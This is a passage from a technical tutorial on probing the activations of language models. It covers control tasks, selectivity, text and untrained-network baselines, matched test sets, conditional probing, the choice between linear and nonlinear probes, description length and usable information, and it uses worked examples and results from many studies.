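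Hewitt and Liang could accept the dependence on the network, since their comparison of ELMo's layers relies on it. But although a difference in selectivity between two probes is informative if they use the same activations, a difference between two networks may mean only that one of them makes words easier to identify. Training can change this in either direction. The untrained Proj0 had a higher control accuracy than ELMo1, while resetting GPT-2 lowered control accuracy, probably because Proj0 kept ELMo's trained word vectors and the reset GPT-2 kept no trained weights.

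There is also no agreed threshold for an acceptable selectivity. Selectivity depends on how hard the control is, how many test words occurred in training, and how much training data the probe had. It can even result from a difference between the two tasks' majority-class baselines. In Li and colleagues' data, always naming the most common tag scores 12.58 on the real task and 6.58 on the control, so a method that had learned only to do this would have a selectivity of 6.00. This difference accounts for prompting's selectivity of 5.48 on the reset network, the highest of the three methods there.

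Normalising each score against its own task's floor solves this problem. On this scale, prompting on the reset network scores 0.006 on the real task and 0.012 on the control, so its apparent selectivity disappears. A paper should also report both raw accuracies, because a selectivity of 20 could come from 97 and 77 or from 40 and 20.

Finally, many tasks have no obvious word type. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. Pimentel and colleagues' alternative compares the activations with a function of them, but Belinkov cites later work that found the two criteria almost equivalent. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count characters, argues that control tasks don't fit its setting. It instead uses a very simple linear probe and a split in which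 no word occurs in both training and test data. With such a split, s is 0 in the ceiling formula, so a word-level control would score at the floor for any probe.

### Building a control for a newer task

The equivalent of a word type is any unit that recurs in the data and that a probe could use to look up a memorised label. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) built controls for 12 tasks this way in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. The unit is a single word for part of speech, a pair of words for predicting a word's probability given the previous word, and a triple for predicting its probability given the previous two. Where the target is a number, they compute selectivity from R² (the share of the target's variance that the probe explains) instead of accuracy.

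Suppose a researcher has 1,000 requests, 25 on each of 40 topics, and trains a probe to predict whether a model will refuse. The probe might just memorise which topics the model refuses. To build a control, the researcher randomly assigns "refuse" or "comply" to each topic, with probabilities matching their overall frequencies, and gives that label to all 25 requests on the topic. They then train the same probe on these labels, at the same layer and with the same penalty. They repeat this for perhaps 20 draws, because with so few topics a single draw could resemble the real labels by chance.

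If the real probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.93 and the control averages 0.95, the probe can clearly memorise a label for each topic. This helps on the real task only if the real labels depend on the topic. If the model refuses half of the requests on every topic, for example, the topic doesn't help predict refusals. The researcher should therefore also score a predictor that uses only the topic. If that predictor does well too, the best remedy is to keep whole topics out of the training data and test on those, so that memorised topic labels no longer help.

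Some tasks need both kinds of random label. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from the reasoning a model writes before answering. They inserted each activation into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. Linear probes predicted this outcome with an average AUROC of 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B. No question had activations in both the training and test sets, so memorising questions couldn't help.

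However, positions in the reasoning recur across questions. Giving each position a fixed random label would measure how well the probe can identify positions and recall their labels. Shuffling the real labels among activations at the same position would preserve any tendency for success to be more common at later positions, and would show how much a probe gains from that tendency alone.

### Six findings that a control overturned

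Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, set a minimum selectivity for calling an answer decodable. The study covers 12 simple tasks, such as naming the colour of an object, on six language models. For each task, an MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units predicted the answer from the activations. A prediction counted as correct if the right answer was among the probe's ten highest-scoring tokens. Nadaf called an answer decodable if the probe's accuracy was at least 0.10 and exceeded its accuracy on the control task by at least 0.05. The control task gave each input a random answer from the task's list and kept that answer the same across eight phrasings of the prompt.

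On object colours, all six models passed the 0.10 mark easily and failed on selectivity. The last column is 1 minus the control score:

| Model | Real score | Control score | Selectivity | Highest possible selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 0.824 | 0.882 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Llama instruct | 0.882 | 0.956 | −0.07 | 0.04 |
| Gemma base | 0.882 | 0.963 | −0.08 | 0.04 |
| Gemma instruct | 0.882 | 0.934 | −0.05 | 0.07 |
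| Mistral base | 0.868 | 0.941 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Mistral instruct | 0.882 | 0.985 | −0.10 | 0.02 |

The task has only about eight colours and the probe gets ten guesses, so it can score very well by listing common colours regardless of the object. Without the control, Nadaf would have reported six findings that colours are decodable, all based on this shortcut.

The control justifies rejecting these findings, but the scores are too close to the maximum to support Nadaf's further conclusion that no decoder in the study could recover object-specific colour information. On three of the six models, even a perfect probe would have failed to beat the control by 0.05. The test set is also small, at a fifth of the 85 objects, or 17, so a difference of 0.05 is less than one object.

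Nadaf split the data so that no test object occurred in training. This is a good way to prevent memorising, but it also stops the control from measuring it. The control instead measures how accurate a probe can be using only the list of possible answers, much as a shuffled-label test would.

Comparing a probe with its control is still useful when the list of possible answers is longer. On the task of naming a word's first letter, the probe for Llama base scored 0.331, more than three times the pass mark, but the control scored 0.309. On Gemma instruct, the probe scored 0.912 and the control 0.346. Ten different letters guessed at random would include the right one 38% of the time, so both control scores are roughly at chance, and only the Gemma probe does much better. For colours, counting only the probe's top answer and using balanced accuracy would lower the chance level to about 1/8, so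 a real difference could show.

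## Comparing with the input text and with untrained networks

A probe can beat guessing, pass a permutation test and do well against a control task, and still show only that the answer was easy to find in the text. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports scores that illustrate this problem. Every method had to identify which of ten emotions a written description expressed, using the same training and test data. The last column rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0.

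| Method | Accuracy | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% | 0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% | 0.01 |
| Probe on the input embeddings | 54.5% | 0.49 |
| Weighted word counts, no network | 54.6% | 0.50 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% | 0.60 |

The layer-11 probe is 53 points above the shuffled-label control but only 9 points above a classifier that counts words. The network made the emotion easier to decode, but word counts alone account for about five-sixths of the probe's advantage over guessing.

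### Classifiers that see only the text

The usual text baseline is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features. TF-IDF represents a text as a list of numbers, one per word in the vocabulary. Each number is how often the word occurs in the text, multiplied by a factor that is smaller for words found in many texts, so "the" counts for little. The classifier ignores word order, except that some versions also count pairs of neighbouring words.

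*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it is more accurate than both always guessing the most common answer and the best text classifier. Besides TF-IDF, the paper tries simple features such as the question's length, how many capitalised words it has and whether it mentions a year. Other studies also require a minimum lead, which *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) sets at 10 percentage points.

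A probe looks better when it is compared with a weak baseline. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled training examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A text baseline should therefore get at least as much training data as the probe.

The type of classifier used for the text baseline also affects the comparison. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes to predict whether a model's written-out reasoning led to a correct answer. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.814 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.809 for one with 8 billion. The text baseline used eleven features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checks its work or backtracks. A logistic regression on these features scored 0.755 and 0.738, while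 an ensemble of decision trees scored 0.778 and 0.773.

Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance that a probe must beat the strongest baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the activations. The probe would have passed against the logistic regression on both models, with leads of 0.059 and 0.071, but its lead over the trees was below 0.04 on both.

The baseline also needs the same text as the probe. Mendi and Bent gave their TF-IDF classifier only the model's input. Probes placed before the model's reasoning beat it only modestly, and probes placed after the reasoning beat it by much more. But the later probes could also draw on the reasoning, which was not in the classifier's input. A fair comparison there would include it.

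A probe can outperform a text classifier overall but do worse on some categories. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compared how well probes and text classifiers identify the operations in a model's reasoning. The probes did better overall on all three models, but the text classifier did slightly better on decomposition, which models tend to express in stock phrases.

A harder test uses examples whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such queries in a task about which capabilities a query calls for. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right about the property that the wording was meant to obscure 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for each of three text baselines. One baseline used sentence embeddings from a separate network, so it wasn't limited to counting words.

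### A rule that uses only length

Subhnil and colleagues also asked where failed reasoning goes wrong. They sampled continuations from successive steps and looked for the first step where hardly any continuations from that step or any later one reached the right answer. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of that point.

Their baseline was a rule that sees only how many steps L the reasoning has. It predicts step

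t = round(f(L − 1))

where f is a single number fitted on other problems. The rule works fairly well because the failing step tends to come late. On the smaller model, the median was 70% of the way through.

On the smaller model, the length rule outperformed two kinds of probe in all 20 runs, which covered two sets of inputs and five random seeds for each kind. One kind was trained on whether the final answer was right, and the other on the success rates of the sampled continuations. The rule did better even though about two-thirds of the test cases were in the success-rate probe's training data, and it also did better when the test left out the problems that this probe had trained on.

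A probe trained directly to identify the failing step came closer to the rule, scoring 46.3% against the rule's 46.9%, but didn't beat it in any of ten runs. Without the rule for comparison, 46.3% might have looked like a success.

The activations may still contain information about the failing step that length doesn't. The probe and the rule disagreed on about a third of the cases, about equally in each direction. Averaging five probes gave a 2.6-point lead with one version of the training loss and no clear lead with another. In about half of the traces, an indexing error also replaced the final step's vector with one from an earlier step, so a corrected study might find more.

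### Embeddings and untrained networks

An input embedding is the vector a network looks up for a token before its first layer runs. A probe on these embeddings measures how much of the score comes from which tokens occur and what training stored about each token on its own.

If the main probe reads the last token of a prompt, a baseline probe on the embedding at that position is easy to beat, because the embedding identifies only that token, which may be a question mark or part of the chat template. When Jiang probed models with 1.4 billion parameters for the type of the innermost open bracket, a probe on the embeddings scored 0.496, which is chance, although the earlier brackets contain the answer. Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens so far gives a stronger baseline, because the average reflects how often each token has occurred.

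Probing an untrained network with the same architecture shows how accurate a probe can be when the weights are random. The network's layers still mix information from different tokens and form new combinations of the input numbers, some of which help a linear probe. This can make the untrained network a strong baseline, as in Alain and Bengio's experiment on handwritten digits.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing with untrained networks because comparing with guessing doesn't separate what the model computes from what was already in the input. In one experiment, a linear probe predicts the location of a place. The researchers kept the model's trained embeddings and randomised the weights of all later layers 100 times. At the last layer, the probe still explained about 38% of the variance in location.

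The random layers made location harder to decode than it was from the embeddings, while the trained layers made it slightly easier. A trained network can therefore beat an untrained one just by passing its embeddings through unchanged. To show that the trained layers added something, a probe on those layers also has to beat a probe on the embeddings.

If the untrained network's embeddings are random as well as its other weights, the trained network's higher probe accuracy may come entirely from its embeddings. Hewitt and Liang's Proj0 avoids this by keeping the trained word vectors. Scoring many random networks also gives a p-value, using the same formula as a permutation test.

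### Random projections

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied how language models assign responsibility and blame. They trained linear probes for five properties of a person in a story, such as whether the person acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm.

Yu and colleagues compared these probes with three controls, including probes trained on shuffled labels, which stayed near chance, and a TF-IDF classifier trained on the story's text. The classifier did worse than the probes at most layers of three models. The comparison was less favourable to the probes on the two smallest models, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, so there is weaker evidence that those networks added information beyond the input text. Yu and colleagues also caution that their controls don't remove every correlation with the wording.

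The remaining control used a random projection, multiplying each activation vector by a random matrix to get 64 numbers and training the probe on those. If the probe can decode a property from these 64 numbers, a high score doesn't depend on having thousands of numbers to fit. The original probes generally did better than this control, but we should expect that for almost any property, including one that the network merely copied from its input.

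Suppose two equally common classes differ along one direction by 4 standard deviations, and the noise is equally large in all 4,096 dimensions. The best linear probe then has an accuracy of Φ(4/2) = 97.7%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Projecting onto 64 random dimensions shrinks the distance between the classes to about √(64/4,096) = 1/8 of its original size but leaves the noise in each remaining dimension unchanged, so accuracy falls to about Φ(0.5/2) = 59.9%.

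Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the actual loss from a random projection is hard to predict. Whatever the loss, the projection tests whether the score depends on the number of dimensions, but it can't separate what the network added from what was already in the text.

### Matched test sets

When a simple baseline does well, researchers can look for test examples where it must fail. Jiang did this for the innermost open bracket, using strings of round and square brackets. The test positions are closing brackets that expose a bracket opened at least eight tokens earlier. At these positions, predicting the answer from the current token gives an accuracy of 0.496, and predicting it from the position gives 0.499. But predicting it from the counts of each kind of bracket so far gives 0.755. If three round brackets and one square bracket are open, for example,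 the innermost one is more likely to be round.

Jiang therefore built a test set matched on these counts and on the last four tokens. A matched pair could look like this:

( [

[ (

Both strings have five opening round brackets, four closing ones and one opening square bracket, and they end in the same four tokens. But the innermost open bracket is square in the first string and round in the second. A predictor that uses only the matched features gives both strings the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right. Its accuracy on the matched set is therefore 0.5, however flexible it is.

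Jiang used this matched set to compare networks trained to output the type with networks trained to output the depth. Probes for the type had these balanced accuracies:

| Network | Trained to output | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | type | 0.530 | 0.728 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| Transformer | depth | 0.498 | 0.545 | 0.543 | 0.542 |
| Mamba | type | 0.573 | 0.630 | 0.804 | 1.000 |
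| Mamba | depth | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.496 |

The third layer (layer 2 in Jiang's numbering, which starts at 0) is the most informative. The fourth feeds the output directly, so a perfect score there is unsurprising in a network trained to output the type. The strings, positions and kind of probe are the same for both groups, so the difference comes from what the networks learned to do. Networks trained on a two-class version of depth also scored low at the third layer (0.560 for the transformer and 0.548 for Mamba), so the difference isn't due to depth having 11 classes and type only two.

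Matching removes only the shortcuts that the researcher thought of. In the pair above, the first token still reveals the answer, because the string that starts with a round bracket is the one whose innermost open bracket is square. A probe that could read the first token from the activations would score above 0.5 on such pairs. The low scores of the depth-trained networks are some evidence that no shortcut is easy to read regardless of how a network was trained. But a network that outputs depth can ignore bracket types, so it may have discarded a shortcut that the other networks kept.

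The contrast between the two groups also didn't recur in models with 1.4 billion parameters, and Jiang limits the claim to the small networks. When Jiang compared the larger models at similar task accuracy, all the probe scores were between 0.84 and 0.88. An earlier comparison had seemed to show a difference between Pythia and Mamba, but the models also differed in how well they had learned the task.

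### What the activations add to a baseline

Activations can lose to a baseline and still contain something that it lacks. Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, explains how to measure this, drawing on the 2021 paper *Conditional probing*. Let B be the baseline's features, R the activations, and Perf the held-out score of a given kind of probe. The ordinary comparison is

Perf(R) − Perf(B)

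and conditional probing measures

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

where [B; R] joins the two lists of numbers end to end. The 0 stands for a list of zeros as long as R, which gives both probes the same number of inputs.

In a small example adapted from Hewitt's, the task is to tell whether a word is a noun or a verb in its sentence, and the baseline and the activation are one number each. The baseline feature b is +1 if the word is usually a noun and −1 if it is usually a verb. The activation r is 0 when the word is used in its usual way. Otherwise, r is +1 if the word is a noun in this sentence and −1 if it is a verb.

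| Word in this sentence | Share of cases | b | r | b + 2r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, as usual | 40% | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Noun, but usually a verb | 10% | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Verb, as usual | 40% | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Verb, but usually a noun | 10% | +1 | −1 | −1 |

A probe on b alone is right in 80% of cases. A probe on r alone is right in the 20% of cases that are exceptions and in half of the others, or 60% in total, so the activations score 20 points below the baseline in the ordinary comparison. But a linear probe on both can compute b + 2r, which is positive for every noun and negative for every verb. Its accuracy is 100%, so adding the activations to the baseline raises accuracy by 20 points.

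Hewitt and colleagues used this method to test Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that probes for part of speech do better on ELMo's first layer because words are easier to identify there. With the input layer as the baseline, the first layer's lead shrank by about half, so the suggestion seems partly right. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer model, part-of-speech information missing from the input layer stayed accessible in much deeper layers than the ordinary comparison had indicated.

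In theory, conditional probing never gives a lower value than the ordinary comparison, because a probe that receives both inputs can ignore the baseline. In practice, an extra input can reduce performance. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combined probes with language models doing the same monitoring task. Many combinations performed better than either part alone, but adding a small prompted model, Gemma-3-1B, made performance much worse than using the probe alone.

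When Subhnil and colleagues added their probe's score to the eleven text features, the AUROC for predicting correct answers rose by between 0.034 and 0.041, to about 0.81 or 0.82. The probe alone has roughly the same AUROC, so the text features seem to add little to it.

A gain of this kind doesn't prove that the network computed anything new. Suppose the label depends on a text's topic, and the baseline features and the activations each reflect the topic imperfectly. Combining them measures the topic better and raises the score, but a better text classifier might have done just as well.

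### Combining the surface features

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tries to cover more of the text's features by combining several kinds in one baseline. The study is about contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training. A probe learns to separate suspect questions from questions the model is unlikely to have seen. The probe may succeed because the model recognises the suspect questions, or just because the two sets differ in topic or style.

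Braun therefore trains a single classifier on four kinds of features: the average input embedding, short sequences of characters, statistics such as length and punctuation, and how probable an unrelated language model finds the text. The excess separability of a layer is then

Δ = balanced accuracy of the probe − balanced accuracy of the surface classifier

Including more features made the comparison more lenient in Braun's simulations because, with limited data, the extra features made it harder for the classifier to find the useful ones. On simulated data without contamination, the classifier's balanced accuracy fell from 0.652 with 96 features to 0.570 with 1,200. A test based on the highest Δ of any layer gave false alarms 3% of the time with 96 features and 98.8% with 1,200. A sensible precaution is to also score each kind of feature separately and compare the probe with the best-performing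 baseline.

Because of this bias, Braun reports Δ but doesn't test it for significance. The test compares layers with each other instead, giving each layer a weight w so that the weights add up to zero. The surface classifier's score then cancels:

Σ w (BA of the layer − BA of the surface classifier) = Σ w (BA of the layer)

Another difficulty is that surface differences can also be easier to read at some layers than at others. Braun estimated that effect by splitting the reference questions into two groups with different surface features, and found that scores could vary by up to 29 points between layers. Subtracting the estimate added a lot of noise. After Braun allowed for that noise, the p-value of the one significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and none of the audits showed contamination.

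Even a perfect correction would cover only the listed features. Braun recommends publishing the list so that other researchers can look for an unlisted feature of the text that accounts for the remaining gap.

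## Choosing between linear and nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe can score 100% on a property that the network never computed. Suppose each activation vector stores two yes-or-no features on separate axes. The first, x₁, is 1 if the text is in English, and the second, x₂, is 1 if it ends in a question mark. All four combinations are equally common. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two features, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

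| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Best straight line | MLP with two hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |

A linear probe computes s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and predicts 1 if s is positive. To get all four cases of XOR right, it would need positive scores for (0,1) and (1,0) and negative scores for (0,0) and (1,1). But the scores in each pair add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which can't be both positive and negative. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, for example by predicting 1 whenever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5.

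Logistic regression doesn't find that line, because it minimises the average loss rather than the number of errors. Neither feature predicts the label by itself, so moving either weight away from zero doesn't lower the loss. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so no other weights give a lower loss either. The probe ends up with zero weights, gives every text a probability of 0.5 and performs at chance.

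An MLP needs only two hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)  u₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The MLP probe outputs 1 if u₁ − 2u₂ exceeds 0.5, which is right in all four cases. Its score holds up on new data, but the probe itself combined the features. A control task that gives each of the four combinations a random label would reveal this, because the MLP can learn those labels too, so its selectivity is zero.

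The network could also combine the two features itself. If a layer adds a third number x₃ that is 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, then x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ equals the XOR, and a linear probe can score 100%.

### Exclusive-ors in language models

Some language models seem to store the XOR of two features (whether exactly one of them is present), even for features that nobody would expect them to combine. The LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports an experiment on statements about the locations of cities. Half of the statements were negated, and each began with either "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B classified almost perfectly whether a statement began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both.

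The author then shuffled the numbers within the model's weight matrices, which erases what the model learned but keeps many statistical properties of the weights. Linear probes on the shuffled network could still decode each feature separately. The probe for the XOR did no better than 75%, the accuracy a straight line can reach when the network doesn't store the combination. The combination in the trained model therefore seems to depend on training, not just random mixing in the layers.

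However, one commenter ran artificial vectors through random networks and found that the XOR did become linearly decodable if the input contained many copies of each feature, as activations in language models often do. Another tried a similar experiment on a different model and reported, with low confidence, over 90% accuracy on the separate features but at most 75% on the XOR. A third suggested that a model may compute one feature slightly differently when the other is present. If the difference is consistent, a linear probe can use it to decode the XOR, even though the model does not use the XOR itself.

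Stored combinations can also harm ordinary linear probes. Code two features a and b as +1 or −1, so that their product ab shows whether they match, and suppose the activations store a, b and c·ab, where c is the size of the combination relative to the features. A researcher trains a probe for a on data where b is always +1. There ab equals a, so the probe uses both axes in proportion to their size, and its score is

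a + c²ab

If b is −1 in the test data, the score becomes (1 − c²)a. With c = 1, the score is zero and the probe performs at chance. With c = 0.5, the score shrinks from 1.25a to 0.75a but keeps the correct sign. This may explain why linear probes often work on new data despite such combinations. In the post's plots, the separate features appeared among the three directions of greatest variation, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

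### The case for linear probes

One argument for linear probes is that the rest of the network can easily use the information they find. Attention and MLP layers in a transformer begin by multiplying their input by a matrix, which takes weighted sums of the input's components. If a property lies along one direction, a later layer can extract it in that first step.

The other argument for a linear probe is that it can compute little itself. It can't compute the XOR of separate features, and in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks it memorised much less than a large MLP. Belinkov cites an early warning that a complex probe may infer features that the network doesn't use.

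Hewitt illustrates this with two boxes that receive hard logic puzzles. One prints the solution in a simple code, and the other prints only a serial number for each puzzle. A very simple decoder can recover the solutions from the first box but not from the second, so its success with the first box shows that the box did most of the solving.

These arguments support trusting a high linear score more than a high nonlinear one, but they don't justify much confidence in a low linear score. If the network stores x₁ and x₂ on separate axes, its next MLP layer can compute their XOR with two hidden units, just as the nonlinear probe did. So a property can be hard for a linear probe to decode even when the network can easily compute it. A linear probe can also decode things that no later layer uses, possibly including the combination of "Alice:" and "not".

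The choice of probe sometimes matters less for comparing layers or networks than for judging a single score. Belinkov reports that in a few studies, complex probes scored higher but gave much the same ranking of the networks' activations. But ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse the order.

### The case for flexible probes

Pimentel and colleagues defend the opposite position. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a property P and the activations R:

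I(P;R) = H(P) − H(P|R)

H(P) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(P|R) is the uncertainty that remains given the activations. The second term is unknown, but a probe's average loss on new data can't be lower:

average loss = H(P|R) + KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so H(P) minus the average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe has a smaller KL divergence and so gives a tighter bound. On this view, one should always use the best probe available, however complex.

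In the XOR example, H(P) is 1 bit. The linear probe gives every case a probability of 0.5, so its loss is also 1 bit and its bound is 0. The MLP's loss can get arbitrarily close to 0, so its bound approaches 1 bit, which is the correct value because the two features fully determine the label. Pimentel and colleagues don't count it as an objection that the probe "learned the task", because they see no difference between learning the task and finding the information.

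To put the estimate in context, they compare the activations with a control function c(R), which keeps only part of them. Their main control function keeps the identity of the current word and discards its context. The gain is

G = I(P;R) − I(P;c(R)) = H(P|c(R)) − H(P|R)

This method measures how much the representation R reveals about the property beyond what the word itself reveals. Unlike a control task, it keeps the real labels and changes the probe's input. For grammatical relations between two words, BERT's vectors gave more information than context-free vectors in all eleven languages, but at most 12% more.

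The estimated gain can be negative, although in theory the true gain can't, because the estimate subtracts one probe's loss from another's and the two probes may fall short of the ideal by different amounts. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that this error is small when both probes fit their data about equally well. If the probe on the activations has a loss of 0.40 bits and the probe that sees only the current word has a loss of 0.30 bits, the estimated gain is −0.10 bits. The first probe must then have missed its ideal loss by at least 0.10 bits more than the second did.

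The position runs into trouble because of Pimentel and colleagues' own theorem that activations which keep all inputs distinct hold as much information as the input S. With W for the current word, the gain becomes

G = I(P;S) − I(P;W)

Neither term depends on the network or its training. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that control functions are useful for studying how much context matters to a property, not representations themselves. Their argument is valid if the question is how much information there is. Comparing networks or layers requires limiting the probe or penalising its flexibility.

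### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) penalises flexible probes by counting bits. In its setup, a sender has the activations and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. With n examples and K classes, a sender who doesn't use the activations needs n log₂ K bits. A good probe shortens the message, because a label to which it assigns probability p takes only −log₂ p bits. But the receiver also needs the probe, and a complicated probe takes more bits to describe.

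One way to count both costs is the online code, where sender and receiver train the same probe as they go along:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe. Both sides then train a probe on those labels, use its probabilities pᵢ to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat. The sender never has to transmit the probe's weights, but if the probe needs many examples, the early blocks take more bits to encode.

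Suppose we train probes on two layers, using 1,000 labels from two classes, and the probes end up equally good. The table gives the average loss per label in each block.

| Labels | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 (no probe) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 101–200 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total | 260 bits | 400 bits |

The final cost of 0.15 bits per label is the same for both layers, but the property is easier to learn from layer A.

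The other method, the variational code, charges for the weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ|hᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights that the sender and receiver agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the code length needed to describe β given α. The second is the code length of the labels yᵢ given the activations hᵢ, averaged over weights drawn from β. This method needs a special kind of probe, whereas the online code works with any existing probe.

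Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data and ELMo, with an MLP that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. These are the results for the online code:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Kilobits: real tags | Kilobits: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
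| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, accuracy on real and random tags differs by less than 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. On layer 0, the MLP is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but still needs far fewer bits for the real ones. The large MLP can memorise arbitrary tags well, but only after seeing many examples. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings and found that description length was stable across them but accuracy was not.

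The method doesn't settle which layer is best. Layer 1 has the shortest code for the real tags, but layer 2 has the larger ratio between the code lengths for random and real tags (6.2 against 5.4), so these two measures disagree just as accuracy and selectivity do.

Description length is still used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that the variational code often overstates the length and that the online code is much tighter. In Voita and Titov's main experiment, however, the variational code was 6% to 15% shorter than the online code in all six comparisons.

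A short code also doesn't show that the network computed the property. If x₁ and x₂ were the only numbers in the activations, an MLP would learn their XOR from a handful of examples, so the code would be short. Researchers still need to compare the result with that of the same probe trained on the input text or on an untrained network's activations.

### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel et al., 2020) recommends reporting a probe's accuracy and complexity separately instead of combining them into one number. A probe is Pareto optimal if no competing probe is both more accurate and less complex, and these probes form the Pareto frontier. If one layer's probes are more accurate than another's at every level of complexity, a researcher can judge that layer better without deciding how heavily to penalise complexity.

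Often the frontiers cross. In this invented example, complexity is the number of hidden units, and a linear probe counts as 0.

| Probe | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 10 hidden units | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 100 hidden units | 0.92 | 0.95 |

*Pareto Probing* summarises a frontier by its hypervolume, which with two measures is an area. Let A(c) be the best accuracy at complexity c or less, and C the highest complexity allowed. Dividing the area by C gives an average accuracy:

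(1/C) ∫₀ᶜ A(c) dc

With C = 100, layer A scores (10 × 0.90 + 90 × 0.91)/100 = 0.909 and layer B scores 0.888. With C = 1,000 and no better probes between 100 and 1,000 units, layer A scores 0.919 and layer B scores 0.944. Which layer scores higher depends on C, which the researcher has to choose because the area is infinite without a limit. It also depends on the measure of complexity. The whole table is therefore more informative than either average.

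Belinkov describes an alternative to the MLP probe, by Cao, Sanh and Rush, that learns which of the network's own weights to mask. It offered a better trade-off between accuracy and complexity than an MLP.

### Usable information

Usable information fixes the set of permitted probes V in advance. The formula in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* replaces both entropies with the lowest average loss that a probe in V can achieve:

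I_V(R → P) = H_V(P) − H_V(P|R)

The first term is the best loss without the activations, and the second is the best loss with them. V must allow a probe to ignore its input, so that adding the activations can't make the best loss worse. As Hewitt explains, a linear probe ignores its input when its weights are zero.

In the XOR example, the usable information is 0 bits if V contains the linear probes and 1 bit if it contains the MLPs with two hidden units. Both figures are correct. If a later layer adds the number x₃, the usable information for linear probes rises from 0 to 1 bit, although the mutual information stays the same. Usable information, unlike mutual information, can therefore reflect the layer's computation.

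The definition leaves the choice of V to the researcher, and a natural choice depends on what will use the information. For a monitor that will run a linear probe, V should contain linear probes. For a claim about what the network's next layer can read, V should contain functions that layer could compute, including some nonlinear ones. Hewitt also argues that any probe gives only a lower bound on what a network represents, since someone may later find a better way to extract it.

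### Othello: a nonlinear code that became linear

The best-known case where a nonlinear probe seemed necessary is Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to decode which squares were black, white or empty. MLP probes did this well but linear probes did not, so the model appeared to store the board nonlinearly.

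Neel Nanda and colleagues then changed the probe's labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "theirs". *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) recounts that the linear code emerged only with the new labels. Logistic regression was then enough. Nanda and colleagues also edited the activations along the probes' directions and showed that the model uses those directions to predict moves.

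The relabelling works because colour is an exclusive-or in disguise. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then the disc is black exactly when

m × t = +1

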